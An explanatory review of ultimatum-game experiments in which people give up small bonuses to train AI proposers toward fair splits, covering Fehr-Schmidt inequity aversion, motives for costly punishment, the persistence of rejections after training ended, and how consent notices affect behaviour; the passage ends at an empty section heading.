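# Whether People Pay Personal Costs to Enforce Fairness Norms on AI Agents

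## The games and how they put a price on fairness

Costly punishment means giving up one's own money to reduce the payoff of someone who broke a norm. Experimental economists have studied it for more than four decades, mostly with strangers, small sums and very simple rules. Their best-known tool is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People refuse far more often than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. Researchers have since added software to these games to test whether people will also pay to make a machine act fairly. The software acts as a partner, stands in for a person, or learns from people's choices. Interpreting the results requires knowing what each choice costs, who bears the cost, and what people do when all the players are human.

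### The rules and the prices

In an ultimatum game, the proposer offers a split of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible.

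Some real responders reject low offers, which economists found more troubling than ordinary generosity. Werner Güth, who ran the first such experiment, and Kocher explain why in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013). Someone who cooperates against her own interest in a group project makes the total larger, so a concern for efficiency could explain her choice. But a responder who rejects $2 "burns money", in their phrase, because she leaves both players poorer.

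In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other cannot refuse the division, so a gift of $2 costs the dictator $2 and does not protect against refusal. In a third-party punishment game, an onlooker watches someone else divide a sum and can spend her own money to cut the payoff of a player who kept too much. Her payment is clearer evidence that she cares about the norm because she was not shortchanged herself.

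Each of these choices sets a bound on what fairness is worth to the person choosing. A responder who rejects $2 shows that stopping the split is worth at least $2 to her, and one who accepts shows that it is worth less. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because a proposer may offer $4 out of kindness or only to avoid rejection.

The price of rejecting an unfair offer also depends on how a study pays its participants. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) had participants accept or reject offers on behalf of another responder. These decisions didn't affect the participants' own pay, so a rejection showed only their opinion about fairness. In *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2022) found that students accepted only half of the offers that gave them less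 than the proposer. But the researchers had told each student that they would receive one offer drawn at random from those they accepted. Under that rule, rejecting a poor offer costs nothing, as long as the student accepts at least one other, and it raises the expected payment. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much people will pay to reject unfair offers.

### What people do with other people

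*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), the usual benchmark for the ultimatum game, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The median sum was $10.

The 16 percent rejection rate is low because most proposers make decent offers. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, tallies 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and only 3.8 percent were below 20 percent. In the main experiments on AI training, responders see unfair offers of $1 to $3 out of $10. They should reject far more than 16 percent of such offers, even when no AI is involved.

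Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero once offers fall below 20 percent. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, say only that responders often reject offers below 20 percent, and Wei and colleagues place the usual cutoff at 30 percent. So an offer of $1 of a $10 pot is very likely to be rejected and $4 is very likely to be accepted, while people differ on $2 and $3.

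The standard source for the dictator game is Engel's *Dictator games*, a meta-study that first appeared in 2011 and covers more than a hundred experiments. Dictators gave away 28.3 percent on average, and 64 percent of them gave something. This average is less reliable than the ultimatum game figure. Grech and colleagues re-examined the treatments in Engel's data and found three different procedures under the same name: in some, half the participants were dictators; in others, everyone both gave and received; in still others, everyone decided but the experimenters carried out only half the decisions. Giving seems to depend on which procedure the experimenters used. A 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann, listed under *Dictator games* in FORRT's catalogue of reproductions, found Engel's results robust with one important exception: dictators give less when the rules also let them take money.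 Giving also drops by about half when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what.

Ultimatum game proposers offer 40 percent on average, while dictators give 28 percent, which suggests that part of the proposers' apparent generosity is caution. Polachek and colleagues draw that conclusion from the general pattern that proposers offer more than dictators give. The 12-point difference is only a rough measure of the caution, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

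The size of the sum at stake affects proposers' offers, though less than one might guess. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, sums ranged from a tiny fraction of national income per head to more than a sixth of it, and the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points across that range. Responders became less willing to reject as the sum grew. In villages in Northeast India, Andersen and colleagues varied the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from under two hours of local wages to about 1,600 hours. With larger sums, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer low offers. People will evidently pay for fairness when a few dollars are at stake, but a $10 game cannot show how much more they would give up for it.

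Two procedural details will matter in games with machines. The first is the strategy method, used in some experiments, in which responders state beforehand the lowest offer they would accept instead of reacting to an actual one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under this method proposers offered more and responders were less willing to accept. The second is where the money comes from. Participants usually get it as a windfall, so they naturally expect an equal split. When Güth and a colleague auctioned off the two roles, equal splits nearly vanished and responders' shares were about a third, consistent with proposers having paid about twice as much for their role.

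### Fehr and Schmidt's formula

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single simple model for all this, and built it on inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal payoffs whether one has less or more than the other. For a player who is behind, the value of an outcome is

own payoff − α × (the other's payoff − own payoff)

The number α (alpha) measures how much a person minds being behind. A person with an α of zero is purely selfish. A player who is ahead loses β (beta) times the gap instead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people mind a disadvantage more than an advantage.

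Take an offer of x dollars out of $10, with x below 5. Accepting gives the responder x and the proposer 10 − x, so the gap is 10 − 2x and accepting is worth

x − α(10 − 2x)

Rejecting leaves both with nothing, hence no money and no gap, and is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects whenever accepting is worth less than zero, which rearranges to

x < 10α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 5 divided by 2, or $2.50. This person rejects an offer of $2, which is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to her, and accepts an offer of $3, which is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

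One can also run the calculation backwards and ask how inequity-averse a responder must be to reject a given offer.

| Offer out of $10 | Rejecting costs the responder | Rejecting costs the proposer | Proposer's loss per dollar given up | Responder rejects if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $9 | $9.00 | 0.125 |
| $2 | $2 | $8 | $4.00 | 0.33 |
| $3 | $3 | $7 | $2.33 | 0.75 |
| $4 | $4 | $6 | $1.50 | 2 |
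| $5 | $5 | $5 | $1.00 | never |

The fourth column shows how much the proposer loses for each dollar the responder gives up by rejecting. That is $9 at a $1 offer but only $1.50 at a $4 offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who has less than the other will give up a dollar if this costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars. For α = 0.5 that threshold is $3, which is the exchange rate at an offer of $2.50. People may therefore reject $1 and accept $4 without changing their minds about fairness, because punishing the proposer is more expensive at $4.

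An α of 0.5 is close to the average of published estimates. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) gathered 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted this model to data. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95 percent interval from 0.302 to 0.642. Under the formula, the mean gives a threshold of about $2.41, and the ends of the interval give $1.88 and $2.81. The interval describes uncertainty about the average. Individuals vary much more widely, from people who accept any offer to people who accept only offers of nearly half or more.

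The formula is worse at predicting what dictators do. Each dollar a dictator gives away costs her a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two, so the formula predicts that she gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above it. Many people instead give $2 or $3, which Fehr and Schmidt concede a linear formula cannot capture. At Nunnari and Pozzi's mean β of 0.331, the formula predicts that a dictator keeps everything.

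### What a rejection expresses

Theories of intention, such as Matthew Rabin's from 1993, hold that people respond to the kindness or hostility behind an act. A $2 offer may anger a responder if the proposer chose it freely, but not if he had nothing better to offer. In theories of reciprocity, people repay good treatment with good and bad with bad. For example, Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* describes responders who get angry at a proposer who shows too little altruism. The Fehr-Schmidt formula, by contrast, counts only the final payoffs.

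Behaviour in one variant of the game is hard to explain by payoffs alone. In a private impunity game, the responder can refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his and never learns of the refusal. By the formula, she should accept, because refusing loses her money and puts her further behind the proposer. Yet *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) reviews literature in which people usually reject unfair offers in this game too. Some of the motive for rejection must therefore be expressive, a refusal to go along with unfairness that would remain even if it changed nobody's behaviour or earnings.

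Economists have often called rejection "altruistic punishment", on the theory that a punished proposer treats the next person better. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues tested this with 16 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. If rejection were a form of altruism, the donors should have rejected more unfair offers than the 28 matched controls, but they did not. Participants who reported more everyday, socially approved kindness, such as holding doors open, did reject more unfair offers, which suggests that rejection reflects respect for norms. With only 16 donors, the study cannot rule out a modest difference between donors and controls. The result is still a good reason to prefer the neutral term "costly punishment" and to be cautious about treating rejection as altruism.

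### Four things a person can do with a machine

Once one of the players is a machine, four acts that look alike on a results table come apart.

The simplest way to pay to enforce fairness is to reject a machine's offer. If a program offers a responder $2 out of $10 and she refuses, she gives up the $2. The program has no use for the $8 it loses, so that money is a loss to a person only if the experimenters have named a human beneficiary, who receives what the machine player earns. The program will make the next responder the same offer unless it has been set up to learn from refusals.

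A participant can also give up money to change what an AI learns. She can press the same button and forgo the same $2, but she knows that her choices will train the AI. Her refusal is therefore also an example for it to learn from, whether the proposer is a person or a program, and the effect may last beyond the round. Participants reject more unfair offers when they know their choices will be used this way.

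A person can also give up money to make an agent act fairly, by deciding in advance how it will divide money for her. If the other side has to accept any division, telling the agent to split $10 evenly instead of keeping $8 for her costs her $3 each time. She isn't retaliating, because no one has treated her badly.

Sharing money with a machine is like giving in a dictator game where the recipient is a program. It may show kindness towards the program, habit, or concern for a human beneficiary, but it does not teach the program anything.

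Only the training choice and the advance rule directly affect what the machine does later. The other two can show how people feel about machines. Without contradiction, a person might accept every stingy offer from a program because they see no one to punish, and still pay to have an AI learn fairness.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula assumes that the player compares herself with the other player, though they treat the question of whom people compare themselves with as an empirical one. If a responder does not count a program's $8 as anyone's income, the formula includes no gap between them, and she should accept even $1. The formula also omits the effect that training an AI might have on other people. Inequity aversion in this model is self-centred, meaning that a player minds gaps between herself and others but not gaps among other people, so the formula has no term for the splits an AI might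 later propose to strangers. A responder with α = 0.5 should reject $2 and accept $3 whether or not a machine is learning from her. If she starts rejecting $3 once she hears about the training, she is giving up $3 for something the formula leaves out, perhaps her own future dealings with the AI or other people's.

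## Rejecting money to train an AI: the ultimatum game experiments

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested whether responders reject more offers when they know that an AI will learn from them. The idea came from Treiman's own use of social media. She explained in GovTech's 2024 newspaper report *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* that she swipes quickly past videos she doesn't want more of, so that the recommendation algorithm learns to show her fewer of them. In 2016, Twitter users did the same thing on a larger scale and with worse intentions when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours.

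Swiping and tweeting are free, so neither example shows how much people would give up to shape an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this using the ultimatum game, where a responder who wants to teach an AI fairness has to turn down money to do it.

### One round as the participant saw it

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played the responder in 24 rounds, each over $10. In 12 rounds the proposer was an AI, and in the other 12 it was a person from a separate experiment. Offers ran from $1 to $6 in random order, and the researchers balanced the amounts between the two kinds of proposer, so neither kind appeared to make lower offers overall.

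Each round opened with a small cross on the screen for 0.75 seconds. An icon then showed for two seconds whether the proposer was a person or an AI. Human proposers appeared only as an anonymous outline. Next came the offer, as a line of text such as "I get $6 and you get $4". Two seconds later, the words "accept" and "reject" appeared on either side of the screen, and the participant pressed F or J to choose, with no time limit.

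In the training condition, the participant also saw a picture of a webcam beside the proposer's icon, with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a small webcam stayed in the corner of the screen while she decided. Before the first round, the researchers had told her that her responses would train an AI and that she would face this AI in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. Participants in the control condition saw no webcam and heard nothing about training, but they did hear about the follow-up session, so expecting to return cannot explain a difference between the groups.

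### What changed when an AI was learning

The researchers preregistered Experiment 1, which had 217 participants. They excluded four who had refreshed the page and landed in the other condition, leaving 110 people in the training condition and 103 in the control condition.

People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than people who did not (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). The two groups did not detectably differ in how often they rejected offers of $4 to $6 (t = −0.55, p = 0.58).

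The effect of AI training on rejections depended on whether the offer was fair (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). This is more informative than the overall number of rejections, because if talk of AI training had merely made people irritable or careless, they should have rejected more offers of every size. A regression on every choice also showed that acceptance rose more steeply with the size of the offer among trainers than among controls (β = 0.17, p = 0.0018). The evidence for an overall effect of training was weaker, barely reaching the usual 5 percent threshold in one analysis (p = 0.04) and narrowly missing it in the other (p = 0.064).

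The paper plots acceptance rates without giving the numbers, so we can't say exactly how much training raised the rejection rate. A rough conversion from the t value puts the gap on unfair offers at about 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect that is much smaller than the ordinary differences between responders.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain the difference in rejection thresholds between the groups. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the formula predicts that the thresholds would match. Participants in this experiment also did not respond significantly differently to offers from an AI and offers from a person, which conflicts with much of the earlier literature.

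### Training an AI that someone else will meet

A self-interested responder could have had good reasons to behave like the trainers in Experiment 1. The trainers expected to face the AI themselves in a follow-up session. Their bonus was 5 percent of one round's earnings in the first session and would rise to 15 percent in the follow-up. Rejecting every unfair offer cost about 5 cents in expected bonus, by a calculation set out below. Assuming the follow-up also paid out a single round, trainers would have recovered that amount if the AI had learned to offer just 34 cents more out of each $10. Kool finds this unremarkable because many studies show people giving up a little now for benefits later, as he notes in an account by TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work.

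Experiment 2 removed the personal benefit for some participants. One group of 127 people trained an AI for themselves, as before. A new group of 107 learned that they would never meet the AI, but that other participants would. The control group had 101 people. The next table gives the comparisons from both experiments. The effect sizes in standard deviations are rough conversions from the t values.

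| Groups compared | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Size of gap | Fair offers ($4 to $6) | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training for self and control | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | 0.36 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and control | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | 0.62 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2: training for others and control | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | 0.69 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04 | 0.29 |
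| Experiment 2: training for self and for others | t = −0.39, p = 0.69 | 0.05 | t = 1.34, p = 0.18 | 0.18 |

People who trained an AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained one for themselves. Treiman and colleagues call this strong evidence that people will spend money to train an AI without any personal benefit, and the comparison with the control group supports them. The evidence that the two training groups behaved the same is weaker. The experiment found no significant difference between them (p = 0.69), but with groups of this size the margin of error is about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. People may therefore have made some extra effort when training an AI for themselves. That couldn't account for most of the difference of 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations between the training groups and the control group, so self-interest is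 at most a minor part of the explanation.

The effect of training for oneself was larger in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, although the instructions were identical. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on either estimate alone and to treat the true effect as between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation.

In Experiment 2, both training groups accepted fewer fair offers than the control group did, which the researchers attribute mostly to offers of $4. In Experiment 1, trainers and controls had accepted $4 equally often. Rejecting $4 is an expensive way to punish someone, since the proposer loses only $1.50 for each dollar the responder gives up. But someone who wants to teach an AI to split evenly has a reason to reject $4, even if she would happily accept it from a person she'll never deal with again.

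### The price of a rejection

Participants saw offers in whole dollars, but their bonus was only 5 percent of what they had earned in one of the 24 rounds, which the researchers drew at random at the end. Rejecting $3 therefore cost a responder 15 cents if that round was drawn, for an expected loss of about 0.6 cents.

With six possible amounts spread evenly over 24 rounds, each amount came up four times. That gives the following prices.

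| Offer on the screen | Bonus lost if the round is drawn | Expected loss per rejection | Expected loss from rejecting all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.8 cents |
| $2 | 10 cents | 0.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| $3 | 15 cents | 0.6 cents | 2.5 cents |
| $4 | 20 cents | 0.8 cents | 3.3 cents |

A participant who rejected every unfair offer had an expected bonus of 12.5 cents, compared with 17.5 cents for one who accepted every offer. At the base pay of $8.50 an hour, the 5-cent difference equals about 21 seconds of work on a task that took about six minutes.

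Even 5 cents overstates what people paid to train the AI. Responders commonly reject offers this low when no AI is learning from them, so only the additional rejections count as a cost of training it. Someone who would normally accept $3, but rejected it three times out of four because of the training message, paid less than 2 cents in expectation. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's announcement of the later experiments, describes players as seeking fairness even if it cost them "a few bucks". If those experiments kept the 2023 bonus rule, rejecting an unfair offer never cost anyone more than 15 cents.

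Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have been too small to tempt anyone away from training the AI. They give the maximum as 15 cents, which is the bonus on a $3 offer, though a $6 offer would have paid 30 cents. They suggest raising the reward step by step to find the point at which people start taking the money, since higher stakes make people more willing to accept unfair offers.

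The comparison between groups is still valid despite the low stakes, because trainers and controls faced the same tiny prices. Something about the training condition must have made the trainers reject more. But stakes this low rule out any estimate of how much people would pay. A responder who rejects $3 shows only that rejecting it is worth at least 0.6 cents to her.

It is also possible that participants never thought in cents. In each of 24 rounds they saw a whole number of dollars on the screen, such as "$3", and they may have responded as if they were dividing $10. The Fehr-Schmidt formula would predict this because it is linear, so shrinking all the payoffs to a twentieth doesn't change the rejection threshold. In that case the choices may look a lot like those from a real $10 game, even though participants mostly weren't going to lose the money they were deciding about.

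### What the AI was supposed to learn

The researchers told people in the training condition that an AI would learn from their choices, but not how. They note that many learning methods fit this description. The AI could have learned from the choices to maximise its own reward, to minimise the participant's reward, or to make fair offers. The results therefore depend on how each participant imagined the AI would learn.

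This gap is bigger than it may seem, because the same rejection has different effects on different learners. Rejecting low offers works quite well against an AI proposer that learns to earn as much as possible. The AI earns $7 if a responder accepts $3, and $6 if she accepts $4. If responders always accept $4, the AI does better by offering $4 than $3 once they reject $3 more than one time in seven. Offering $4 also beats offering $2 once they reject $2 more than a quarter of the time, and beats offering $1 once they reject $1 more than a third of the time.

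But it works only up to $4. To push the AI to an even split, responders who always accept $5 must also reject $4 more than one time in six. A participant thinking like this would behave like the trainers in Experiment 2, though nothing in the data shows that anyone reasoned this way.

AIs trained in other ways would learn different lessons. An AI that imitates responders would learn when to refuse an offer but not how to make one. An AI designed to keep the participant's earnings low would learn that stingy offers work, since people reject them and get nothing. The researchers expect that people would adapt if they knew the training method, and would probably punish an AI more if they knew it was maximising its own reward.

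The 2023 paper describes no model, learning algorithm or test of what an AI had learned from the choices. It also doesn't report results from the follow-up session, whose main purpose was to give participants a reason to care about the AI. The experiments are therefore evidence about people who believe they are training an AI, but not evidence that the forgone money made any AI fairer. That belief is enough to test whether people will pay, and participants who doubted they were training an AI would have made the measured effect smaller.

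### The five experiments of 2024

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. In all five, people shifted towards teaching the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly.

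The first two set-ups that GovTech describes closely match those from 2023. In one, people trained an AI that they would face later; in the other, they trained an AI that somebody else would face. The results were also the same, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as seven independent confirmations.

In the 2023 experiments, the trainers saw a picture of a webcam on their screens and the controls did not. People often behave better when they feel watched, so the trainers might have rejected more offers to look good to an imagined observer. In another version, the researchers removed the picture from the training condition, and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer. The picture therefore can't be the only cause, but the trainers may still have felt watched, because people who know that their choices will train something also know that someone is interested in those choices.

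In another variant, described by TRIADS, the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would encounter the AI after the training, and the results were again very similar. This bears on Treiman and colleagues' 2023 explanation that people train an AI fairly for others in the hope that others will do the same for them, since nobody can return the favour if nobody will encounter the AI.

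The variant also casts doubt on one explanation for the results of Experiment 2 in the 2023 paper, that trainers were protecting later participants from a stingy AI. If people reject offers just as often when there are no later participants, concern for them cannot be the main cause. People may have assumed that the AI would be used outside the study, or they may simply think that an AI ought to be fair, whoever deals with it. Kool told WashU that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, in people who weren't really thinking about future consequences. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

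### Rejecting after the training has ended

The most surprising result came when participants played the game again two or three days later. The researchers told them explicitly that their responses would not train an AI this time, but those who had trained one in the first session kept rejecting offers as they had before. If the second session paid the higher bonus promised to participants in 2023, each rejection also cost three times as much as in the first session, up to 45 cents for a $3 offer in the round drawn for payment.

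Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual. Psychologists generally call a response habitual when a familiar situation triggers it more or less automatically, even after the original reason for it has gone. The return session fits that description in one important way, because participants kept up the behaviour after the researchers removed the reason for it.

Participants had little practice, which is evidence against a habit in the strict sense, the kind that makes people drive to their old office on a Saturday. The first session lasted about five minutes. If it had the same 24 rounds as in 2023, each participant saw only 12 unfair offers and could take as long as they liked over each one. At least three other explanations fit the same facts.

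Treiman's participants may have changed their minds about what is fair. Someone who has spent five minutes turning down $3 to train an AI may come to see $3 as a worse offer than she used to. Zhang and colleagues had participants respond to offers for themselves, then decide for another responder in a learning phase, and then respond for themselves again. In the first and last phases every offer supposedly came from a different stranger, so participants weren't retaliating against anyone in particular. The study concludes that people can learn an aversion to inequality from the preferences of others. The parallel is loose, because Treiman's participants weren't shown another person's preferences. But if their standard of fairness did change, the lasting effect was a preference they could have given reasons for.

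A more mundane possibility is that people reused an old answer. Most responders probably settle on a minimum acceptable offer early, then remember it and stick to it when they see the same kind of offers on the same screen a few days later. They may also like to be consistent. On this account, the control group also kept its own, lower cutoff, and the gap between the groups persisted because neither had a reason to reconsider. Kool's remark that participants could have been "taking the easy way out" was about the training session, but it would apply here at least as well.

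A participant told in one session that the researchers are using her choices to train an AI may not fully believe, two days later, that they have stopped. Comparing the people who returned is also valid only if the training and control groups lost similar kinds of participants between sessions. If the training message made fair-minded people more likely to return, the groups would differ in the second session even if no individual had carried anything over from the first.

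Of these, the reused answer seems the simplest explanation, since it requires neither rapid habit formation nor a change of values. Researchers could test it by making the game look different, for instance by using a sum of $37 or making the participant the proposer. A remembered cutoff should then matter less, and a habit tied to the screen and the keys should disappear. A new standard of fairness should persist, and should also show up when researchers ask people what a fair offer is. Changing the sum while keeping the keys and the layout could help separate the habit from the remembered cutoff.

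If the behaviour persists only because people remember a cutoff, it would distort the next few sessions of the same task and probably little else. A changed standard could affect how people deal with each other, and would mean that five minutes of training an AI had altered what they will accept from a person. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) later examined whether people reject offers out of intuition or deliberation. Kool's research group, the CDM Lab, lists a further paper as submitted, on how information about AI training affects behaviour.

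## Why people do it, and whether they must know about the training

When a responder's choices train an AI, she may turn down $3 because she wants a better offer from it next week, or because she wants strangers to get one. She may also simply dislike being offered $3, or suspect that the researchers hope she'll refuse it. Her refusal looks the same in every case, so researchers can tell these motives apart only by changing the game until the motives lead to different choices.

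### Five motives and what each predicts

Expected gain is the easiest motive to test. If trainers give up a few cents now because they expect a fairer AI to earn them more later, only people who will meet the AI themselves should reject more unfair offers. The 2023 results count against this motive, since people training an AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people training one for themselves.

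If people reject unfair splits to train the AI to treat others fairly, they should reject more only when someone else will encounter it later. TRIADS describes a variant without later encounters, in which people still rejected more. A wish to uphold fair splits would explain this, because it doesn't depend on anyone benefiting from the training.

Reciprocity among participants, the hope that others will return the favour, is an indirect form of self-interest. Treiman and colleagues proposed testing for it by letting people take part only once, so that they can't benefit in a later session, and seeing whether they stop enforcing fairness. The variant without later encounters is close to that experiment, though not identical, and people in it still enforced fairness.

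Anger is another possible motive. Pillutla and Murnighan argued in 1996 that unfair offers make responders angry and so more willing to punish. This may well explain why people reject $2 at all, but the control group saw the same $2 offers as the trainers and presumably got just as angry. If anger explains the trainers' extra rejections, knowing about the training must make people either angrier or more willing to act on their anger. A sense of power might make them more willing to act. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what influences responders, lists studies in which people accepted unfair offers because they felt they were in a weak position or could not punish. People whose refusals will shape an AI have more influence than usual, so they might accept fewer unfair offers.

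Finally, participants may guess what the experimenter wants and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A trainer who reads "Offer used to train AI" in every round could easily conclude that the study is testing whether she will set the AI a good example. She should then reject more offers no matter who will meet the AI later, even if nobody will. A demand effect would therefore explain the results of the variant without later encounters as well as a wish to uphold fair splits does.

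Two results make a pure demand effect less likely. First, participants could see in every round whether the proposer was a person or an AI, which strongly hinted that the researchers were looking for a difference. Participants eager to please the researchers should have treated the two differently, but no clear difference appeared. Treiman and colleagues suggest that playing online may have made people feel less obliged to differentiate. However, participants couldn't tell from this hint which proposer to favour, whereas they could infer fairly clearly from the hint about training that the researchers wanted fairness. Second, former trainers kept rejecting offers in the return session after the researchers had told them that the training was over. Participants trying to please the researchers would more likely have changed back, unless they also wanted to look consistent.

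### An AI that answers offers instead of making them

In the original game, the AI learned to make offers, so both selfish and fair-minded participants could have a reason to reject low ones. In three experiments published in 2025, Treiman and colleagues reversed the AI's role. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI to respond to proposals, which either they or other participants would make in a follow-up session. They told others nothing about training.

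Suppose the AI copies a participant's choices, and she will later propose splits of $10 to it. If she accepts every offer now, even $1, the AI will accept $1 from her and she can keep $9. If she rejects everything below $4, the AI will do the same, and the most she can keep is $6. Accepting unfair offers therefore earns her more now and up to $3 more per round in the follow-up.

In the original game, a selfish trainer had to weigh money now against money later, but here both are reasons to accept.

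The table shows, for each explanation, how often trainers would reject unfair offers compared with the control group if that explanation were correct. It lists concern for the people who will interact with the AI separately from the wish to uphold fair splits, because the two lead to different choices when the AI is the responder.

| Explanation | AI learns to make offers | AI learns to answer the trainer's own offers | AI learns to answer other people's offers |
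|---|---|---|---|
| Future gain | More, if she will meet the AI | Less | The same |
| Reciprocity | More, if strangers will meet it | The same | Less |
| Concern for the people who meet the AI | More, if strangers will meet it | The same | Less |
| Wish to uphold fair splits | More | More | More |
| Anger at the offer alone | The same | The same | The same |
| Pleasing the researchers | More | More | More |

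In the last column, kind people reject less because an AI that accepts low offers lets the people who propose to it keep more money. If the AI refuses $2, a human proposer gets nothing, and nobody loses the $2 it gave up unless a person would have received the AI's earnings. A trainer who rejects low offers is teaching the AI to punish people, so somebody who cares mainly about how much other participants earn should train it to accept.

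Treiman and colleagues found that participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which counts heavily against the explanation that they were seeking future gain. A trainer who wanted money should have rejected fewer offers than someone in the control group, so even equal rejection rates would have been a problem for that explanation. But equal rates would not be enough to support the explanation that trainers wanted to uphold fair splits. The trainers could have been answering as they always do, perhaps because they thought an AI that is learning to respond should learn how people really respond.

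The reversal has a weakness, because it gives an added incentive to accept low offers only to participants who would be willing to make such offers themselves. Human proposers offer about 40 percent on average, and many offer half. A participant who intends to offer $5 in the follow-up gains nothing then from having trained the AI to accept $1. Accepting low offers still pays her more in the first session, but that is equally true for the controls.

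Some participants may also have misunderstood the reversal. To see why accepting low offers pays, a responder has to imagine herself as the proposer in a later session, facing an AI that has learned from her responses. Someone who skipped this step might have relied on the simpler idea that refusing low offers teaches an AI to be fair. Her rejections would then seem principled even though they came partly from a misunderstanding. Asking each participant how much she could keep if the AI accepted $1 would identify most such cases.

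### Whether the rejections are intuitive

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition when training the AI. They treat rejecting an unfair offer as the intuitive choice, which follows social norms, and accepting it as the deliberate choice, which maximises personal gain. They infer from the rejections that people were probably following their intuition.

This confuses what people want with how long they think about it. A person can decide after careful thought that she would rather lose 15 cents than accept an unfair split, and another can take the money without thinking. The choices are good evidence that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but they are evidence of fast thinking only if rejection is the fast response.

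Psychologists disagree about whether people reject unfair offers on impulse or after deliberation. Some hold that slower, controlled thinking leads people to reject them, a view that Halali and colleagues named the deliberate negative reciprocity hypothesis in 2014. In one study, people with greater heart-rate variability, a marker of self-control and emotion regulation, were more likely to reject unfair offers, although other researchers have questioned this. People who did better on a test of stopping a movement also rejected more unfair offers. These are only correlations, but they would be surprising if people rejected offers just because they failed to stop and think.

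*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) suggests that thinking about an AI doesn't make people decide more intuitively either. It found that people see AI as rational and humans as emotional. Participants in its ultimatum game who thought they faced an AI competitor made more economically rational decisions than those who thought they faced a person. For a responder, that would mean accepting more low offers. The comparison is indirect, because competing against an AI differs from training one. People who calculate their gains against a competitor may well still act on principle when an AI is learning from them.

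Varying response time would be a better test of whether intuition produces the extra rejections. The 2023 experiments had no time limit, so nobody had to act on impulse. Researchers could require some participants to answer within a second and others to wait ten seconds. If intuition is the cause, the gap in rejections between trainers and controls should widen under time pressure and narrow after the delay. The test needs controls because hurrying people could change how often they reject offers even when no AI is learning.

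### Consent, awareness and reading

In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the trainers could not avoid hearing about the AI. Outside the laboratory, privacy regulation increasingly requires organisations to disclose AI training and obtain explicit consent to it, but people usually get a consent notice that they can agree to without reading. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, examined whether such a notice is enough to change how people play the ultimatum game.

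A consent notice could change the choices that an AI learns from. People who agree may differ from people who refuse. Knowing about the training may change people's behaviour by itself, or their behaviour may change only if they read how the AI will use their choices.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like participants who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

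When a large majority of people consent, leaving out those who refuse can have only a limited effect on the data. Suppose four in five people opt in, and those who refuse would have rejected unfair offers 20 percentage points more often than those who opt in. The rejection rate among those who opted in would then be only 4 points below the rate for everyone.

The non-readers' behaviour is more interesting because they had just agreed to the training and so knew about it. If merely mentioning AI training made people angrier at low offers, it should have made the non-readers angrier too. They should also have been affected by the simplest kind of demand effect, in which any hint of the researchers' interest makes participants behave better.

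### Whether reading is the cause

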